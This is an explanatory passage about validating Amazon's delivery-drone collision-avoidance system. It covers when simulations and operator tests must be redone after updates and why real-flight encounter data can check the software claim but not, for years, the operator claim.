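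Computer tests can also become outdated. Amazon's simulation relies on error statistics for its current detector. If an update changes a sensor, as one did before the two crashes in Pendleton, a simulation based on the old errors may wrongly indicate that the system is safe. Engineers have to measure the new errors in flight, in both rain and sunshine, before relying on the simulation again.

The company can rerun thousands of simulated encounters after every update at little cost. Tests with operators are expensive, so whether to repeat them should depend on what has changed. A new menu colour hardly justifies testing another 30 operators. But if an update alters the alarms, the time available to respond, or the way drones move in an emergency, the tests should be repeated because the earlier results no longer apply to the operator's job.

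Monitoring real flights can fill some of the gaps. *The Role of Resilience in Advanced Air Mobility* (Henneberry, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) notes that large-scale operational data do not yet exist for this kind of aviation and argues for continuous monitoring as services grow. Close encounters are more useful to monitor than accidents because they happen more often. By the company's figures, a fleet flying 1,000 hours a day would have about one encounter a day. After 300 days, the company could check its claim about the avoidance software against about 300 real encounters.

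The claim about the operator would take much longer to check. If the software failed in one encounter out of 100, the operator would have to step in about once every 100 days, and collecting 30 such cases would take more than eight years. Better software would make the wait longer. Most of the evidence about the operator will therefore have to come from simulator runs, and the company will need new runs whenever an update changes the failures the operator has to catch.
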